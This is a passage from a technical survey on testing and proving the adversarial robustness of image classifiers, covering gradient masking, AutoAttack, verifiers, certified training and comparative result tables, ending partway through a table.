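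## Testing robustness with adversarial examples after adversarial training

The robust accuracies in the previous sections were measured with attacks, so they are only as reliable as those attacks. When an attack finds fewer failures after adversarial training, the boundary may have moved beyond the budget for more images, or it may be as close as before and the attack may have missed it. The second case happens under gradient masking, when gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that the boundary lies farther from the data in a truly robust model, while in a masked model only the direction of the gradient has changed.

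Even with a perfect search, a test can also be misleading if it leaves out image changes that occur in use or includes changes that alter what the image shows.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, looks for the change within ε that raises the loss most. A minimum-distance attack, such as DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and so estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary.

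The invented table below gives the ℓ∞ boundary distances of five images, in steps of 1/255, for two models that classify all five correctly.

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 20 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 12/255 | 0% | 60% |

Model A passes on every image at 8/255 but fails on every image at 12/255. Model B fails on two images at both budgets. Someone who tested only at 8/255 wouldn't know that model A has an adversarial example just beyond that budget for every image. Real networks can behave like model A. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that a network trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

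A tester can also estimate such distances with a fixed-budget attack by repeating it at different budgets and recording the smallest budget that works for each image.

### Checking whether the search works

If an attack leaves many images correctly classified, the tester can check the attack by raising the limit on how much it may change each image. With no limit, an attacker could replace each image with one from another class, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists the failure of an unlimited attack to fool the classifier on every image among five warning signs of gradient masking.

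| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Allow changes of any size | Some images stay correctly classified |
| Raise the budget substantially | The attack succeeds hardly more often |
| Compare one-step and multi-step attacks | The one-step attack succeeds more often |
| Compare with an attack that uses no gradients | The attack without gradients succeeds more often |
| Try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget | Some cause an error where the gradient-based attack found none |

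The last three checks all assume that an attack that uses gradients and takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes fewer steps or doesn't use gradients. If it does worse, its gradients are probably unreliable.

Another useful check is to run the attack with more steps and random restarts. Robust accuracy should fall at first and then settle. If it is still falling at the largest number of steps, the attack hasn't converged. Even a settled value can be too high, because PGD usually takes steps of a fixed size, and its loss can level off after a few steps well below what a better choice of step size would reach.

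Passing all five checks doesn't rule out a problem. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case. For example, comparing one-step and multi-step attacks doesn't detect catastrophic overfitting, because the multi-step attack works properly on a network with that problem.

### How gradients come to mislead an attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They developed new attacks that broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Used on their own, the six had accuracies between 0% and 9% under these attacks.

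Some of the defences passed the image through a step with no useful gradient. Rounding the colour values, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere because the output stays constant between jumps. Athalye and colleagues kept such a step when computing the prediction but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Since rounding hardly changes the image, its approximation can leave the image as it is.

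Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient depended on one random draw. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. A few defences ran the image through so many rounds of computation that gradients became too large or too small to use, and attackers had to rewrite the search in terms of other variables.

PGD training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues, who invented it, had already run all five checks.

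The usual training loss can also mask gradients. With two classes, its gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class's score is 10 points higher, that probability is about 0.00005. Multiplying all scores by 20 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it raises the lead to 200 points and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

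This can happen without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) used standard training to teach networks to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on voting ballots. For one 20-layer ResNet, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles they tested. Some of their networks seemed partly robust to changes of unlimited size. A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores solved the problem.

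### The four parts of AutoAttack

By 2020, so many defences had failed under better attacks that it was hard to judge a new one without an independent test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack as such a test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

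| Part | Uses gradients? | What it looks for | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | Yes | The highest loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Yes | A change within the budget that makes a chosen wrong class win | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| FAB | Yes | The smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class win | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
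| Square Attack | No | An error within the budget, by trying random changes | 5,000 tries |

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the perturbation budget. At set points in the search, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The DLR loss removes the dependence on scale. In its basic form, it is

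DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves it at −0.5. With only two classes there is no third score, so Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt the formula for their ballots.

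The new loss reduced measured robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. Across the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful version of PGD with the usual loss. It fell to 54.0% under APGD with the same loss, and to 48.5% under APGD with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

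### Masking inside adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks usually pass these tests, but individual training runs can produce networks that fail. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions for the original and the attacked image. The two runs in the table differ only in their random seeds.

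| Test | Ordinary run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A researcher who compared the runs by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose the one with gradient masking, although it is only about half as robust. The Square Attack results reveal the masking, because an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't do so much better than PGD.

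Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points lower under Square Attack than under PGD. With the settings in the table, seven of ten runs were masked. Raising β, the weight of the robustness term, from 3 to 6 reduced this to at most one of ten, while lowering it to 1 caused masking in all ten. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made masking more common.

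A network can lower the TRADES penalty either by moving the boundary away from the training examples or by making the training attack fail. Li and colleagues believe that the masked runs made the attack fail. To detect this during training, they treat the loss as linear around the attack's end point and estimate how much higher it could still go within the perturbation budget. The estimate is near zero when the attack has converged, and it jumped when masking began. Some runs later recovered without intervention, but Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the inputs whenever the estimate gets too high.

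### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026). Researchers also still use the 2018 tests for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports several of them alongside its AutoAttack results.

Testing an unusual defence often requires an attack designed for it. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* presents one for networks with extra "dummy" classes. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. To test such defences, it uses 200 steps of PGD, with gradients averaged over random draws.

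The overestimate can be large. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps.

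The rule for combining the predictions masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues used existing techniques to get around this. They attacked a version of the defence that took a plain average of the predictions, and the resulting images lowered the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

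A simple test would have revealed the problem earlier. The test replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one every time, but the attack in the defence's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues had also made a mistake, but in the opposite direction. Their first attack ran in stages and measured each change from the result of the previous stage rather than from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the budget. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. This kind of error is easier to catch than a missed adversarial example, because anyone can measure the change to an image and run the classifier on it, but no similar check can show that an adversarial example doesn't exist.

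Software errors also affect the comparison of attacks. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They combined the smallest change that any attack found for each image into a best-known result, and scored each attack by how close it came:

score = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

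The curves plot robust accuracy against the budget, from zero up to ε₀, the budget at which the best-known result leaves no image correctly classified. For model B in the invented table, the clean accuracy ρ is 1, ε₀ is 20, and the area under the best-known curve is the average distance, 11.6. Suppose an attack finds distances of 3, 8, 15, 16 and 24. The area under its curve up to 20 is 12.4, so it scores (1 × 20 − 12.4)/(1 × 20 − 11.6) = 7.6/8.4, or about 90%.

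The two best attacks for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 were versions of APGD, scoring 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several. But two implementations of the same attack could differ widely. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 91%, while the version in a popular library scored 26% because its default number of restarts used up the allowed passes too soon. Two library versions of DeepFool scored 41% and 32% for ℓ2 changes, so distances measured with DeepFool may be well above the true distances.

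Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tracked 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, so a smooth, steady attack is not evidence that a network is robust. The step at which the prediction first became wrong distinguished these networks better.

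Breaking a defence now mostly takes careful work with known techniques, so it is a natural task for AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench* (early 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three models a written test plan for medical classifiers, including a one-step gradient attack and a simple walk towards the boundary. Two of the models completed all 18 of their runs correctly. This automation is useful, but the attacks in the plan were weak.

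In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that even robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that newer problems are harder to evaluate. A test of an image classifier limits how much the image can change and clearly defines failure, and automated attacks find the worst cases. Someone attacking a chatbot can write any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model makes mistakes and may be open to attack. Companies also update their models without notice, so others can't repeat the test.

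Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack, which Rando and colleagues accept for typical attacks but not for the worst ones. They recommend that researchers who want to measure progress choose narrow, well-defined problems, as the field once did with small changes to images.

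### Whether a flatter boundary helps the attacker

Adversarial training seems to leave the boundary flatter near the data, and Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that this helps some attacks. They define the robustness gain as

η = ℓ2 size of the change that fools the adversarially trained network / ℓ2 size of the change that fools the standard one

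On 1,000 ImageNet images, the perturbations DeepFool found had a size of 3.618 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 17 times the 0.209 for a normally trained one. But DeepFool took fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, with the median falling from four to two and the maximum from 15 to four. DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step, so it needs fewer steps when the network is closer to linear.

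Many real attackers see only the predicted label. They can start from a point on the boundary, try many small changes around it, and use the labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The estimate is better if the boundary is flat. In tests on 300 images, adversarial training improved robustness less against these attacks than against DeepFool, and the improvement grew as the attacker made more queries.

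Even when the gain was lower, fooling the adversarially trained network still took larger changes than fooling the standard network with the same number of queries. The gain can also fall because an attack does badly on the standard network. Suppose a change of 0.2 is enough to fool the standard network and 3.6 is enough to fool the adversarially trained one, but an attack finds changes of 4 and 12. The measured gain is then 3 instead of 18, although the boundaries are the same. A tester who uses a weak attack on both networks may therefore underestimate how far training moved the boundary.

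A comparison of two label-only attacks is better evidence that flatness matters. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the standard network, but it found much smaller adversarial changes on the adversarially trained network with the same number of queries. Testers without access to a network's gradients should probably include an attack that assumes a nearly flat boundary.

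### Changes that alter the true class

All the tests so far count a prediction as correct if it matches the original label. But a change within the budget can alter the image's true class, and a model that keeps its original prediction is then wrong. Tramèr and colleagues studied this error, called excessive invariance, which standard robustness tests count as a success.

To create such changes, they took MNIST digits and found the most similar training image of a different digit for each, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each digit to resemble that image as closely as the budget allowed. They made 100 images this way for each budget, and one of the researchers altered others by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

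| ℓ∞ budget | How the changes were made | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues gave the images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that budget, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels just 12% of the time. The proof correctly guaranteed that the prediction wouldn't change, but it should have changed when people's labels did.

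Adversarial training made a network less likely to agree with people on images whose correct label had been changed by a perturbation. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, a network with standard training agreed with people on 33% of these images, and a network with PGD training at the same budget agreed on none. The comparison used few images. The standard network was also wrong on two thirds of them, so adversarial training isn't the only cause of the error.

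Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than the standard network, so a small training budget doesn't prevent the problem. The budget used to make the images was still arguably too large for the task. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, and a budget of 0.4 can turn black (0) into 0.4 and white (1) into 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. Tramèr and colleagues agree that people should choose budgets more carefully.

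They argue that no single perturbation budget can be right, because norms don't reliably measure how much an image changes to a person. In one ImageNet example, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any budget large enough to include the harmless noise also allows the change to a pineapple.

On CIFAR-10, the reply is stronger for the usual budget of 8/255 than for larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, and some training methods use budgets of 32/255. The problem is smaller at 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found enough invalid images to affect comparisons between the best networks.

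Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training reduced the error. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the standard network.

### Norms and changes not used in training

A network can also pass a test because the test changes inputs in the same way that training did. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness to adversarial examples under other norms.

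A linear classifier shows why. Its input has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.2 each, all pointing to the correct class. As in the earlier example with two inputs, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 reduces the weights of the weak features to zero. The input's distance to the boundary is then 1 in both norms.

To maximize the ℓ2 distance instead, we make the weights proportional to the input. The ℓ2 distance is then √5, or about 2.24, but the ℓ∞ distance is only 5/21, or about 0.24. Only the first classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, and only the second is robust at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

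An attack with a small budget can miss large drops in accuracy caused by changes outside that budget. For example, some adversarially trained networks have poor accuracy in heavy fog, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can't detect this because fog changes many colour values by much more than 8/255.

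## Proving robustness after adversarial training

An attack succeeds once it finds a single adversarial example, but a proof has to rule out all of them. On the 255-step colour scale, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value up to 17 levels. A CIFAR-10 image can therefore have as many as 17^3072 altered versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can test them one by one. A verifier, a program that looks for a proof, works with the whole set at once. It computes, or bounds from below, the smallest lead of the correct class y over any other class i:

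min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and i ≠ y of f_y(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ)

If the result is above zero, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Choosing weights that make one robust is probably harder still in the worst case, because the weights must withstand every change an attacker could make, while the attacker needs only one that works. Marro (2022) proved in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* that choosing such weights is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

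### Splitting ReLUs into cases

Once a verifier knows whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. The verifier checks this by calculating a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each unit's input over all perturbations within the budget. A unit is stable if l is at least zero, so that it always passes its input on unchanged, or if u is at most zero, so that it always outputs zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable and the verifier may have to consider both cases.

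Unstable units can each be on or off, so k of them have up to 2^k combinations, about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends more on its number of unstable units than on its size. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

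Many exact verifiers pass the cases to a general-purpose optimiser. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding. Each unstable unit, with input s and output z, gets a switch a that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. The optimiser can often discard large groups of combinations without trying them, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially.

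### Bounds instead of cases

A small example shows how a verifier can sometimes avoid the cases altogether. Suppose a network with one input x computes

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

and predicts the correct class when y is above 0.25. The original input is 0 and the budget is 0.5, so x can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

The first unit's input lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so this unit is stable and outputs x + 1. The second unit is unstable. If x is negative, it outputs zero and y = x + 1, which is at least 0.5. If x is positive, y = x + 1 − x = 1. The true minimum of y is 0.5, so the network is robust on this input.

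Interval bounds keep only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first unit outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at least 0. This bound is below the threshold of 0.25, so it doesn't prove robustness. It is too low because it combines the first unit's output at x = −0.5 with the second unit's output at x = 0.5, and x can't have both values at once.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. They replace an unstable ReLU with the straight line that joins its two end points, which never lies below it:

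ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) = 0.5x + 0.25

Then y is at least x + 1 − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75. The lowest value of this bound is 0.5, at x = −0.5, which proves robustness without splitting anything.

Here the linear bound equals the true minimum because the line touches the ReLU at x = −0.5, where y is lowest. In a deep network, the gaps between lines and ReLUs add up from layer to layer, and the bound is usually below the true minimum. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore combine both approaches. They compute linear bounds first, and if these are too loose, they split the problem into two smaller ones and bound each again. Given unlimited time, such a verifier can determine whether any input is robust. A verifier that uses bounds alone is faster but can fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

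### Does adversarial training make proofs easier?

There are reasons to expect adversarial training to make robustness easier to prove. In the earlier linear example, ℓ∞ training drove one of two weights to zero, and Xiao and colleagues found many near-zero weights in adversarially trained networks. Fewer weights give the optimiser a smaller problem to solve. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that interval bounds became tighter as the attack used in training took more steps.

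These effects are too weak to make exact proofs practical. Xiao and colleagues started from a small MNIST network with PGD training at a budget of 0.1 and added one measure after another:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 99.2% | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 99.0% | 82.2% | 22.0 s |
| + removing weights near zero | 99.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 s |
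| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.9% | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on unstable units | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.5 s |

The verifier's time limit was an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. The last two networks both had about 95.1% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, so the penalty on unstable units did not change robustness to this attack, though it did let the verifier finish more proofs.

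For each unit, this penalty is −tanh(1 + u·l). The product u·l is negative only if the unit is unstable. In the example with one input, the stable unit has u·l = 0.75 and a penalty of −0.94, while the unstable one has u·l = −0.25 and a penalty of −0.64. Training lowers the total penalty, so it pushes units towards stability.

On MNIST, the penalty made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it made verification only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it raised certified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5% and accuracy under PGD from 31.3% to 26.8%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units.

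Their comparison doesn't include a network with standard training, so it can't show whether PGD training helped or hurt. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, compares standard training with PGD and FGSM training. On one small MNIST network, 59 times as many queries ran out of time after PGD training as after standard training, and 69 times as many after FGSM training. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the share of images for which the verifier couldn't settle any query was 30% after standard training and 62% after PGD training.

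Robustness is probably harder to prove after adversarial training partly because the training moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs. In a standard network, a verifier can often settle a query at once by finding an adversarial example. When the boundary is farther away, more queries need a full proof. The hardest queries have perturbation budgets close to the boundary distance, so their budgets are larger too, which leaves more units unstable.

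Zhu and colleagues' verifier, Agrify, reduces this computation by first running an attack, PGD, to find any adversarial example. The nearest adversarial example can't be farther away than the one PGD finds, so the exact search can stop at that distance. The smaller search range gives tighter limits on each ReLU and fewer unstable units.

The verifier Agrify's largest reported speedup was on adversarially trained networks. This rests on one MNIST network, on which Agrify took 1,028 seconds for 98 images and an older exact verifier, MIPVerify, took 36,495. On three ordinary MNIST networks, Agrify was three to seven times faster than MIPVerify but slower than another verifier, Venus. However, the "adversarially trained" network was trained using a provable bound on its errors instead of PGD examples, so the result provides little evidence about PGD training.

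### Certified training

Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the true worst-case loss, rather than the loss that an attack finds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's value, layer by layer. It calculates the upper bound of a weighted sum from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. At the last layer, it computes the loss as if the correct class's score were at its lower bound and every other class's score were at its upper bound.

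The network with one input shows how much the PGD loss, the true worst-case loss and the interval bound can differ. Let the score F be y − 0.25 and the loss log(1 + e^(−F)). For positive x, y is always 1, so the gradient is zero and a PGD attack that starts there stays at a loss of 0.39. The true worst-case loss, at x = −0.5, is 0.58. The interval bound is 0.83, which is high enough to allow a misclassification, though none is possible. Certified training would therefore go on changing a network that is already robust, which helps explain why it lowers clean accuracy so much.

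Networks trained with tighter bounds often turn out worse, even though tighter bounds should reduce this problem. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound. The table shows the tightness of each bound and the certified accuracy, at a budget of 0.3, of the network trained with it. To measure tightness, they applied each bound to one network with standard training and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget.

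| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than intervals. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the best possible weights for a tighter bound certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for a looser one, so training with hBox must be failing to find those weights. They give two reasons for this failure.

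A small change in the weights can make the loss jump. CROWN uses the same upper line as in the example above, but it chooses between two lower lines for an unstable unit: zero if −l is at least u, and the unit's input otherwise. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, it uses zero. If a small change in the weights raises u to 0.51, CROWN switches to the other line, and the lower bound at l drops from 0 to −0.5. The gradient before the jump does not reflect this change. hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) also have jumps.

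The other reason is sensitivity. With some tight bounds, including DeepZ, the loss depends on the weights in such a complicated way that the gradient is unreliable even for a small step. Interval bounds have neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues tried to modify the tighter bounds to fix these problems, but improving one property often made another worse.

Most recent methods keep the intervals and mix them with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

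(1 − α) · loss on PGD examples + α · interval loss

where α controls the balance. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. Neither training loss is a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss, so the proof has to come afterwards, from a verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy at the same budget

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the PGD part of this mixture with advice from a second network. They first train a "teacher" with PGD, then train a "student" of the same design with the loss

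(1 − α) · KL(teacher(x), student(x + δ)) + α · interval loss

where δ is a PGD change computed against the student. The student learns to predict for the attacked image what the teacher predicts for the original.

The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target for the difference between two classes' scores. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by log 8, or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps increasing it. Melis and colleagues think the finite target makes the student easier to certify.

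The comparison of teachers and students gives all three accuracies at the same budgets. The networks have seven layers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher (PGD) | 99.5% | 99.0% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Student | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher (PGD) | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
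| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher (PGD) | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher (PGD) | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

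"About 0%" means that α,β-CROWN proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images tested, the true share it could prove in that time might be as high as about a quarter. Even so, the contrast with the students is very large. On MNIST at 0.1, AutoAttack failed on 99% of the teacher's images, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the ten it tried.

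For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, less than 1% of images withstand the attacks without being proven robust, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But the student is less accurate than its teacher, by 20 points on clean images and five points under AutoAttack. On MNIST, the student is almost as accurate as its teacher.

At 8/255, the teacher brings no clear gain over earlier methods. Melis and colleagues list five earlier methods for ReLU networks with certified accuracies between 35.2% and 35.6%, and their own method reached 35.6% when they trained it again for another comparison, so its lead is within the variation between runs. At 2/255, its 65.1% is half a point above the best earlier method and nine points above plain IBP. The highest certified accuracy they list at 8/255 is 40.4%, for SortNet, which uses special units that limit how fast the outputs can change.

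The ranking of certified training methods also depends on how carefully researchers tune each method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched for settings that balance clean and certified accuracy, and compared each method's full range of results. Plain IBP was among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered more, while MTL-IBP and SABR were among the best when certified accuracy mattered more. In Melis and colleagues' tables, by contrast, plain IBP has the lowest clean accuracy of the ReLU methods on CIFAR-10.

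The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of 8/255 is still more than 30 percentage points below RobustBench's record of 73.7% robust accuracy. The model that holds the record is much larger and was trained on far more data, so the gap reflects both how poorly proof methods scale and how much robustness they fail to verify.

Certified training can also help against attacks. De Palma and colleagues trained with a mixture of single-step attacks and interval bounds, tuned for robust accuracy. They found that this prevented catastrophic overfitting and, in some settings, matched five-step PGD training. With shallower networks and longer training, plain IBP beat ten-step PGD training at large budgets on CIFAR-10. PGD training itself does poorly in these cases, so they don't remove the gap at the usual budgets.

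### Near-exact boundary distances

A verifier can also measure an input's distance to the decision boundary. Bosman and colleagues tried a larger budget whenever a proof succeeded and a smaller one whenever the verifier found an adversarial example. The distance lies between the largest budget at which a proof succeeded and the smallest at which the verifier found an adversarial example.

For 11 of 12 small MNIST networks with standard training, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve, with many short distances and a few very long ones. Adversarial training lengthened the distances for both the least robust images and the rest. The log-normal shape mostly disappeared on MNIST, but the pattern was roughly the reverse on traffic signs, so there seems to be no general rule.

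Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images, even after adversarial training. This doesn't rule out robust overfitting, in which networks become more robust on training images than on new ones. With about 100 images in each group, their statistical test can't detect a gap of less than about 19 percentage points between the two groups' robustness curves, and the effect of robust overfitting could easily be smaller than that in these networks.

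The measurements became much less precise for larger networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the average gap between the proved budget and the nearest known adversarial example was 0.012 after standard training. PGD training widened the gap to 0.037, making the distances harder to measure precisely, while DiffAI training narrowed it to 0.006. Bosman and colleagues call DiffAI an adversarial method, but it trains on bounds, which makes it a form of certified training. They left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their analysis because so many queries failed.

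Exact distances also show how much attacks overestimate them. For the UG100 dataset, Marro trained each of six very small networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, in three ways: standard training, PGD training, and PGD training with Xiao and colleagues' additions. On about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marro compared the shortest change found by seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool and random noise, with the true shortest change from MIPVerify. The table averages the results over the three MNIST networks and over the three CIFAR-10 networks.

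| Data | Training | Average overestimate | Overestimate below 1/255 | Images solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.1% | 97.5% of images | 96.8% |
| MNIST | PGD | 5.2% | 68.4% | 92.5% |
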